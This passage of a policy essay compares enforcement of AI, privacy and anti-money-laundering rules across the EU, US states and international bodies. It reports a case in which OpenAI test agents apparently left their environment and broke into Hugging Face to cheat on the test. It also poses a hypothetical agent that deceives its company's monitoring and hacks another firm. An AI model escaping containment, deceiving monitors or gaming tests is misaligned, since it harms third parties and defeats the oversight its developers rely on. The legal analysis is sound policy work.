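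The Commission therefore also approached the companies that bring users to these tools. On the ban's first day, it used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps away from users. The next day, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). A count taken this early is more useful as a baseline than as evidence that the ban has failed. Some authorities may wait for the Commission's guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

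### What the EU postponed

The same package of amendments delayed the duties that would have given national authorities most of their work. The AI Act classes some systems as high-risk and requires their developers to test them, keep records and allow for human oversight. For systems used in areas such as biometrics, education, employment and policing, these duties will start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, they will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the systems in each group.

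Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the change through Parliament, said it was about "establishing legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The delay also helps governments that were slow to set up their authorities.

If an employer in Lisbon used hiring software in 2027 that ranked women below equally qualified men, Portugal's AI authority could not yet enforce the high-risk duties against the developer. An applicant could still use discrimination or data protection law, but without the testing and records that the postponed rules will require.

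### Three American state laws

The three main American laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, apply to developers and not to the businesses that use the models.

| Law | Applies from | Who enforces it | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Attorney general | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
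| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Attorney general | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The main duties in California's and New York's AI laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, California's attorney general can reach their offices, staff and records without help from another state.

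The state fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The state laws may do more by requiring companies to publish their safety promises, because an attorney general can then sue a company for deceiving the public if it breaks them.

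### One incident, four deadlines

Suppose an AI agent doing routine work at a San Francisco developer deceives the company's monitoring system and breaks into another firm's computers. Engineers discover this at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. The company accepts that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is the threshold for reporting a model's deception under California's law.

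| Rule | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| California, if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Tuesday 2 March |
| New York | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March |
| EU code of practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Saturday 6 March |
| California, in other cases | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March |

The EU code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

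New York's 72-hour deadline is less strict than it looks because it runs from when the company determines that an incident has occurred, while California's 15 days run from discovery. If the company's lawyers took ten days to decide, the New York report would be due on 14 March, only two days before California's.

The company could write one report by the earliest deadline and adapt it for each government, so the overlap should add little work. The definition of an incident matters more. In California, a developer's loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or injury. A company whose agent broke into another firm without hurting anybody could therefore argue that it had nothing to report, unless the agent's behavior met the separate test for deception.

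### Washington's attempts to override the states

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funding from the states.

An executive order directs federal officials but cannot repeal a state's law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws and has contested each federal attempt since that December. Colorado's AI law has become the test case in court, according to *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from Addicting Info.

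In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed the Great American AI Act, which would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

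The freeze would cover laws on AI *development*, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would therefore be most at risk, while laws against making fake nudes would probably survive.

Congress has not passed the bill, so the state laws stand. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects these laws to survive November's midterm elections but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard.

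### When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The largest case so far about damage by AI agents began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models and agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test, according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). Nobody at OpenAI had told them to break in. Alston & Bird pointed out that earlier AI hacking had involved a malicious person or some step-by-step human direction, and this apparently involved neither.

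Several authorities could claim jurisdiction over the break-in. The US federal government enforces the national hacking law, OpenAI is based in California, and Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York. The European Commission's claim was weaker because it gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August, after the break-in, and because at least one of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI had not put on the market.

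By 24 September, the FBI had announced no investigation, and its director, Kash Patel, had suggested that it would focus on people who create models to commit crimes (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). In mid-October, Mills (2026) reported in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that prosecutors had filed no charges.

The states moved faster. In August, fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. They told it to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing and stop this kind of testing until it could show that the testing was safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, opened a formal investigation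 that month and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

Bonta sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the community. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from them.

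OpenAI had told Bonta's investigators about 80 incidents involving loss of control and access to outside networks and websites, but Bonta says it withheld the details needed to assess them. There is no published breakdown of the incidents, so they could include minor events as well as serious ones. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified, and that OpenAI has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents.

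### A hacking law that needs a guilty person

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US federal hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant got into a computer deliberately and knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, according to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like an indictment with a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent", but no employee did what the reports describe.

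Prosecutors cannot charge the agent instead. In August 2026 the federal appeals court that covers California held that the hacking law treats a person, not the agent, as the one who gains access, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). Someone who deliberately sends an agent into a website without permission can therefore be liable, but the ruling doesn't help when nobody chose the target.

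Proving that OpenAI was careless would not be enough either. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that even the law's provisions on reckless or accidental damage require an intentional intrusion, so negligent hacking is not a crime under it. Many countries punish drivers who kill someone through gross carelessness, but this law has no equivalent for developers.

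Some lawyers think a developer's knowledge could help show intent. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, told CyberScoop that only the first company this happened to could say it did not know its models might behave this way. The 80 incidents strengthen that argument. But a prosecutor would still have to stretch the law, because knowing that some agent may someday break in somewhere is different from knowing that it is entering a particular computer without permission. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to call the companies' conduct intentional.

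Mills reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the law to "AI agent operators". Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring charges under the current law but doubts that an amendment would help, because hacking laws are supposed to apply to any technology. A broad amendment could also make people criminally liable for their agents' accidental errors, such as when a shopper's assistant logs in to the wrong account.

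Civil law is a better fit because it can punish carelessness. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developer to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked and is responsible even without wanting the tiger to attack anyone. In California's suit, Bonta similarly does not have to show that anyone wanted to hack Hugging Face. The suit concerns what OpenAI knew about its models, what safeguards it had and what it told the public.

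Public nuisance is still an uncertain basis for the case. California courts have used it to hold paint companies responsible for lead paint in homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out an opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, finding that the lower court had stretched the doctrine too far. The judge may also ask whether a test that went wrong at a private company endangered the public. The claim that OpenAI's safety promises misled people is probably easier to fit into existing law.

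The gap in criminal law could also obstruct investigations abroad. Mills reports that OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health website around September. If Australian police wanted OpenAI's internal records, they could not use their CLOUD Act agreement to target Americans, and would need mutual legal assistance (MLA). American officials might then question whether an unintended break-in is a crime in the United States, and Australia could fail to get the records.

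### State or federal, national or central

Supporters of federal control object mainly to having many different state laws. In his executive order, Trump argued that fifty sets of state rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that some state laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models. He also objected that states regulate conduct beyond their borders. New York's law, for example, could affect how a company in San Francisco handles its models, although Californians cannot vote for New York's legislators.

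The complaint about start-ups is weak against these three laws, because their main duties fall on companies with very large revenues. It applies better to broader state laws on how ordinary businesses use AI. The complaint that state laws reach beyond the state's borders is more serious, but a federal law meant to set a national standard, and not simply to reduce regulation, would have to replace the state rules with rules of its own.

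Defenders of state enforcement stress speed. Bonta has argued that AI is changing quickly and that states offer the necessary "flexibility and responsiveness", according to the California Attorney General's Office. The Hugging Face case supports this, since California sued within four months, while no federal charges had been filed by mid-October. It also supports having more than one enforcer, because if a single national authority had decided not to act, nobody else could have. But the state that acts first also chooses the defendant, and OpenAI can fairly ask why it is the one in court when its rivals reported similar failures.

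In the EU, the argument for central enforcement is mainly about capacity. A small country's authority would struggle against a developer with a large legal team. Relying on one country is also risky. The Irish privacy regulator, for example, has to deal with most of the largest technology firms because they have their European bases in Ireland. But national authorities work in the language of the people who complain, and they can act when the Commission is slow or is negotiating with Washington over something else.

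The American dispute is only partly partisan. Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over harms to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General's Office called it the first such case by a state in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. At least eight states were suing the company by the time California, under a Democrat, joined them.

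## Would fewer enforcers or common rules work better?

Several authorities have brought separate cases against OpenAI, as others did against Clearview. A single investigation and decision looks cheaper. Governments have tried several ways of joining up enforcement in other fields, and the results can be assessed. The main international proposals for AI date only from November 2026.

### One regulator acts for everyone

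Under the "one-stop shop" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, a company that operates across the EU deals with one lead regulator, in the country where it has its main European base. If an Austrian woman believes that Instagram has misused her data, she can complain in German to the Austrian regulator, which passes the case to Ireland, where Instagram's owner, Meta, has its European headquarters. The Irish regulator investigates and drafts a decision. If other regulators object and the Irish regulator won't give way, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute.

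The system resolves many cases. Regulators began 1,299 joint procedures in 2025, and 572 of them led to final decisions, according to EDPB (2026). The hardest cases, however, are concentrated in Ireland. ComplexDiscovery's *EU agrees on GDPR cross-border enforcement reform* reports that 87 percent of Ireland's cross-border complaints concerned ten companies. By September 2023 Ireland had completed 79 percent of the complaints it handled as lead regulator. In May 2024, the privacy group noyb's open cases there had been waiting an average of two years and eleven months, according to its own tally, *DPC Ireland*. noyb mostly takes on the largest companies, so that average is more representative of contested cases than of ordinary ones.

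A lead regulator can also be too lenient. In one of noyb's early cases, an Austrian and a Belgian challenged Meta's legal grounds for using personal data in advertising. The Irish regulator at first accepted Meta's argument and proposed fining it €28 million to €36 million for other failings at Facebook. Regulators elsewhere objected, and the EDPB overruled Ireland. The final Facebook fine was €210 million, about six times the top of the proposed range, but the case took roughly four years.

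noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls it alarming that only 1.3 percent of cases before EU privacy regulators ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. Ireland's share was 0.26 percent. But France's was lower still, at 0.10 percent, and Irish Tech News reports that Ireland and France are the only countries to have issued more than €1 billion in GDPR fines. A regulator that settles many small complaints and fines a few giants will always have a low rate. Ireland put 163 amicable settlements through the joint procedure in 2025, 41 percent more than in 2024, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. The share of cases that end in a fine is therefore a poor measure of leniency.

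Even a regulator that imposes large fines depends on companies for information. Ireland fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 because staff in China had access to Europeans' data. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* reports that TikTok admitted in April 2025 that it had stored some of that data on servers in China, which contradicted its earlier evidence. The Irish High Court upheld the findings in June 2026 but left the amount of the fine for a later judgment.

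### What the EU's reform changes

In November 2025 the EU adopted deadlines for cross-border GDPR cases (Pingen 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*). According to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, the deadlines apply to cases that begin after 2 April 2027, so they don't cover Ireland's inquiry into Grok.

The new law, *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (European Parliament and Council, 2025), gives the regulator that receives a complaint six weeks to pass it to the lead regulator. The lead regulator then has six weeks to accept the case and 15 months to draft a decision, plus up to 12 more if the case is complex. The other regulators have four weeks to object, and the lead has a month to issue the final decision. A case without a dispute could therefore take about 20 months, or 32 with the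 full extension, which is only slightly less than the 35 months that noyb's open cases had already waited.

A decision that misses the deadline is still valid, so the deadline does not force a slow regulator to act. But if the lead regulator extends its deadline and then misses it, the reform lets another regulator that has warned of a need to protect people impose a provisional measure in its own country. Austria could restrict Instagram in Austria this way, but it would have to wait more than two years. Regulators can still use an older emergency procedure sooner if they can show urgency. EDRi's *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025), a critique from a network of digital rights groups, argues that the reform leaves lead regulators too much discretion and gives complainants too little access to their own case files.

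### Governments that inspect one another

A lead regulator needs a shared law and a court with authority over the countries involved. Canada and Cambodia share neither. FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, works without them. Its members evaluate one another's laws and check whether police, courts and banks apply them. In the current round, which reached Canada in June 2026, each country receives a list of improvements to make within three years, according to FATF (2026).

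FATF puts countries with serious gaps on its "grey list", which commits them to an action plan with deadlines. Those with the worst gaps go on a blacklist, and FATF asks other governments to make their banks take extra precautions or to apply stronger countermeasures. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) point out that FATF has no legal authority to make a country change its policies. Lagarda and Verastegui Lira, in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, note that a grey listing does not restrict transactions either, but may make banks more cautious because they fear closer scrutiny and a later blacklisting.

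Listing seems to change laws and official activity. Researchers have linked it to more states adopting laws against terrorist financing. South Africa left the grey list in October 2025 after a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions of serious money laundering, according to Daily Maverick (2025). It is less clear why governments respond. The usual explanation is that investors leave listed countries, but Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, reran models that were supposed to confirm this and call the evidence mixed. The financial effect is also hard to measure because banks may reduce their business with a country during its evaluation, before the listing date that researchers use for comparison.

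Evidence that listing reduces crime is weaker. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* reports that terrorism was still rising three years after countries were listed. Terrorism may already have been rising in those countries, so this does not prove that listing failed. But it suggests that new laws and more prosecutions may do little to reduce the underlying crime.

Cambodia is the most relevant test for scam compounds. FATF's evaluators flagged weak financial controls in Cambodian casinos in 2017, and FATF put the country on its grey list in February 2019. It removed Cambodia in February 2023, six months after the mass escape that led officials to investigate the compound where Winta was held. An evaluation published that August found that checks on who was fit to run a casino were still weak. The Diplomat's *FATF is Behind the Curve on Cambodia's Cyber-scam Compounds*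 argues that FATF had yet to show publicly that it grasped the danger. Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then FATF's president, replied that leaving the list does not make a country immune to financial crime, and that Cambodia's next assessment would begin "in the next few years".

That timetable is the main weakness of peer review against this kind of crime. FATF listed Cambodia before the pandemic, when most of the casinos had not yet become compounds, so a country could satisfy inspectors about old problems while a new one grew. Pressure from a single powerful government seems to have worked faster. In August 2026, Cambodia's central bank revoked the licences of three banks that the United States had sanctioned over alleged links to scam networks, according to DW's *ASEAN members closing ranks as cyberscam threat escalates* (2026). Cambodia was not on FATF's list at the time.

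Listing also relies on the government controlling the place where the crime happens. Myanmar is on the blacklist, but banks need only apply extra checks to it, not the countermeasures used against Iran and North Korea, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF may add countermeasures if it sees no progress by February 2027, according to 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026), a report on FATF's October meeting. Countermeasures would raise the cost of sending money to ordinary families in Myanmar, while the militia that protected KK Park could keep taking its share in cash or cryptocurrency.

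### Several authorities on one case

Two or more EU countries can sign an agreement to form a joint investigation team for a particular case. Members can share evidence directly, without a mutual legal assistance (MLA) request for each item. France and the Netherlands used one in 2020 against EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with drug traffickers, after French police got into its servers. Europol counted more than 6,500 arrests worldwide by June 2023. France kept its hacking method secret on national security grounds, and defendants in several countries complained that they could not test the evidence against them. Rules that make it easier for prosecutors to share evidence should also give defendants some right to test it.

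The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a crime plan for 2026 to 2035 that also calls for joint investigations and shared intelligence. According to DW, ASEAN works by consensus and relies on each government to carry out the plan. Myanmar's parliament has voted for the death penalty for people who run scam centres, which will make it harder for countries that oppose execution to share evidence with Myanmar.

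Regulators in different countries can investigate together, but doing so doesn't give them each other's powers. Britain's Information Commissioner and Canada's Privacy Commissioner jointly investigated the genetic testing company 23andMe after hackers took data on nearly seven million people. The two offices shared the work and the evidence, and in June 2025 both found that the company's security had been inadequate. The British office fined the company £2.31 million, but Canada's commissioner had no power to fine it.

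Several other arrangements mostly improve regulators' capacity. The EDPB runs taskforces on particular cases and a pool of experts who help national regulators. Online-safety regulators, including Ofcom and Australia's eSafety, have had an international network since 2022, but it cannot issue orders to companies. Shared testing would be a sensible next step. Ofcom tested Grok while several other regulators were investigating the same product. If confidentiality rules allowed, the regulators could have shared one set of tests, provided each ran some from its own country, since Grok's restrictions varied by location.

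### What governments propose for AI

The most advanced new initiative is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise to warn one another of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Since nothing defines when testing is appropriate, a company can keep its promise without letting anyone test a model.

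Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That deadline seems ambitious compared with the UN's cybercrime treaty. The General Assembly voted to begin work on the treaty in December 2019 and adopted the text five years later, and it has still not taken effect. A framework finished in one year could probably contain principles but not binding duties.

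Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the Compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 has an advantage over the Paris Call because both the United States and China are members, but its agreements are not legally binding. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI bill. Until Parliament passes such a bill, British regulators could enforce the Compact only where existing laws cover the same conduct.

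*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a stronger version, in which an international body would certify countries instead of companies, partly on FATF's model. Member states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries. This would have real force because each government already has the power to block imports at its own border. But customs officers cannot stop people from downloading a model, and the body would have to notice a change in a certified country sooner than FATF did in Cambodia.

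A more modest idea is shared incident reporting. A common form would save developers a little work, but it would help regulators more, because they could see that several developers had reported similar failures before any of those failures caused serious damage. Leaked reports could help hackers, so governments would need to agree on who may read them.

Governments could also accept one another's audits, and drug regulators already do something similar. Since 2019 the United States has been able to rely on every EU country's inspections of European medicine factories, after spending several years assessing the inspectors. If the EU accepted the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, a developer could avoid paying for the same examination twice, but a careless auditor would then mislead regulators in both places.

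| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies have signed | None |
| UN framework | A request to governments | None so far |
| Manchester Compact | Britain plans to negotiate it in 2027 | None likely, unless states pass their own laws |
| Certification of countries | Academic proposal | Import bans by member states |
| Shared incident reports | Academic proposal, though some states already require reports | Only under each state's law |
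| Mutual recognition of audits | Academic proposal | Only under each state's law |

### The case for keeping many enforcers

If there is only one enforcer, nobody else can correct its mistakes or act when it decides not to. Meta would probably have paid a much smaller fine if Ireland had decided the case alone. American claimants obtained more from Clearview than the European regulators did, and California sued OpenAI without waiting for federal prosecutors. Nobody planned these second chances, which existed only because several authorities had power over the same conduct.

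Separate enforcers can also try different approaches. When Grok's images spread, three Asian governments blocked the chatbot while Ofcom opened an investigation, and other governments can now compare the two. A world regulator would have had to pick one in the first week, leaving nothing to compare it with.

The most serious objection to a single enforcer is the power it would have. If it could remove a fake nude everywhere, it could also remove a satirical video everywhere, and control of it would become worth fighting over. In a body where each state has one vote, China might get its proposed offence of AI falsehood adopted. Borders protect dissidents abroad as well as the man who defrauded the bookkeeper, and there is no obvious way to end that protection for him while keeping it for them. Joint teams come closest to doing so, since each country decides case by case whether to take part.

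People who want fewer enforcers reply that the overlap burdens small firms the most. They are partly right, even under the GDPR. A large company with a Dublin office has one lead regulator, but a ten-person start-up in Halifax with European customers and no European office could hear from 27. If answering each regulator's questions took a hypothetical 20 hours, the start-up would spend 540 hours, about 30 percent of one employee's working year. In practice, tiny foreign firms seldom face that many regulators. Governments can also reduce the burden on small firms without merging the enforcers, as California and New York did by applying their main AI duties only to the largest developers.

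The other reply is that offenders choose the weakest regulator. Scam syndicates' choice of locations is good evidence of this for organised fraud.

The evidence is mixed on whether lawful companies choose locations to escape strict enforcement. Google and Facebook opened offices in Dublin well before the GDPR took effect in 2018, so they cannot have gone there to escape strict enforcement of it, and low taxes and an English-speaking workforce are enough to explain the choice. Having an office in a country also does not guarantee that its regulator will handle the case. In 2019 the French regulator fined Google €50 million, even though Google had its European headquarters in Ireland, because it thought the Irish company did not really make the decisions in question. An NYU blog post describes the case as one that should have gone through the GDPR's one-stop shop.

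OpenAI is a more suggestive example. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks until the company added privacy notices and an age check. Italy could act alone because OpenAI had no European base. In February 2024 OpenAI made an Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users, which gave it Ireland as lead regulator. OpenAI had ordinary business reasons for the change, and the GDPR encourages such arrangements, but the change also limited Italy's power to act alone.

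### Which obstacle does each model remove?

The entries below are judgements based on these records, and the columns are the four obstacles from the first section.

| Model | Legal power | Evidence | Capacity | Political will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead regulator | Strong, but only inside a union with a common law | One case file, though the company still holds the facts | Can overload one small country | Depends on the lead, unless others can overrule it |
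| Peer review and listing | None | Little help in a single case | Identifies gaps but does not pay to fix them | Some effect over years, where the government has control |
| Joint investigation | Each authority keeps its own | Strong | Richer partners can lend staff | Only willing countries join |
| Voluntary AI pledges | None | Early warnings, if companies send them | Some outside testing | Little beyond embarrassment |
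| Separate enforcers | Each only at home | Each gathers its own | Duplicated | Another authority can act if one refuses |

A lead regulator would not help the bookkeeper, because no court sits above both Canada and the country where the caller works. A joint investigation would help most if the caller had moved to a hotel in Vietnam, where police have charged such a group. If he were still somewhere officials protected him, none of the five models would produce an arrest soon. Listing might eventually make that protection more expensive, but her money would be gone by then.

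A lead authority would work better for an AI developer with offices in Europe and the United States, especially if the authority lost its exclusive power when it missed a deadline. The EU's privacy reform has a version of this rule, but its 27-month deadline is too long for a product like Grok, whose images spread within days. The rule would also be difficult to copy between the EU and the United States, because it relies on a shared law that already gives every EU regulator power over the company. The reform only decides which regulator can use that power at a given time.
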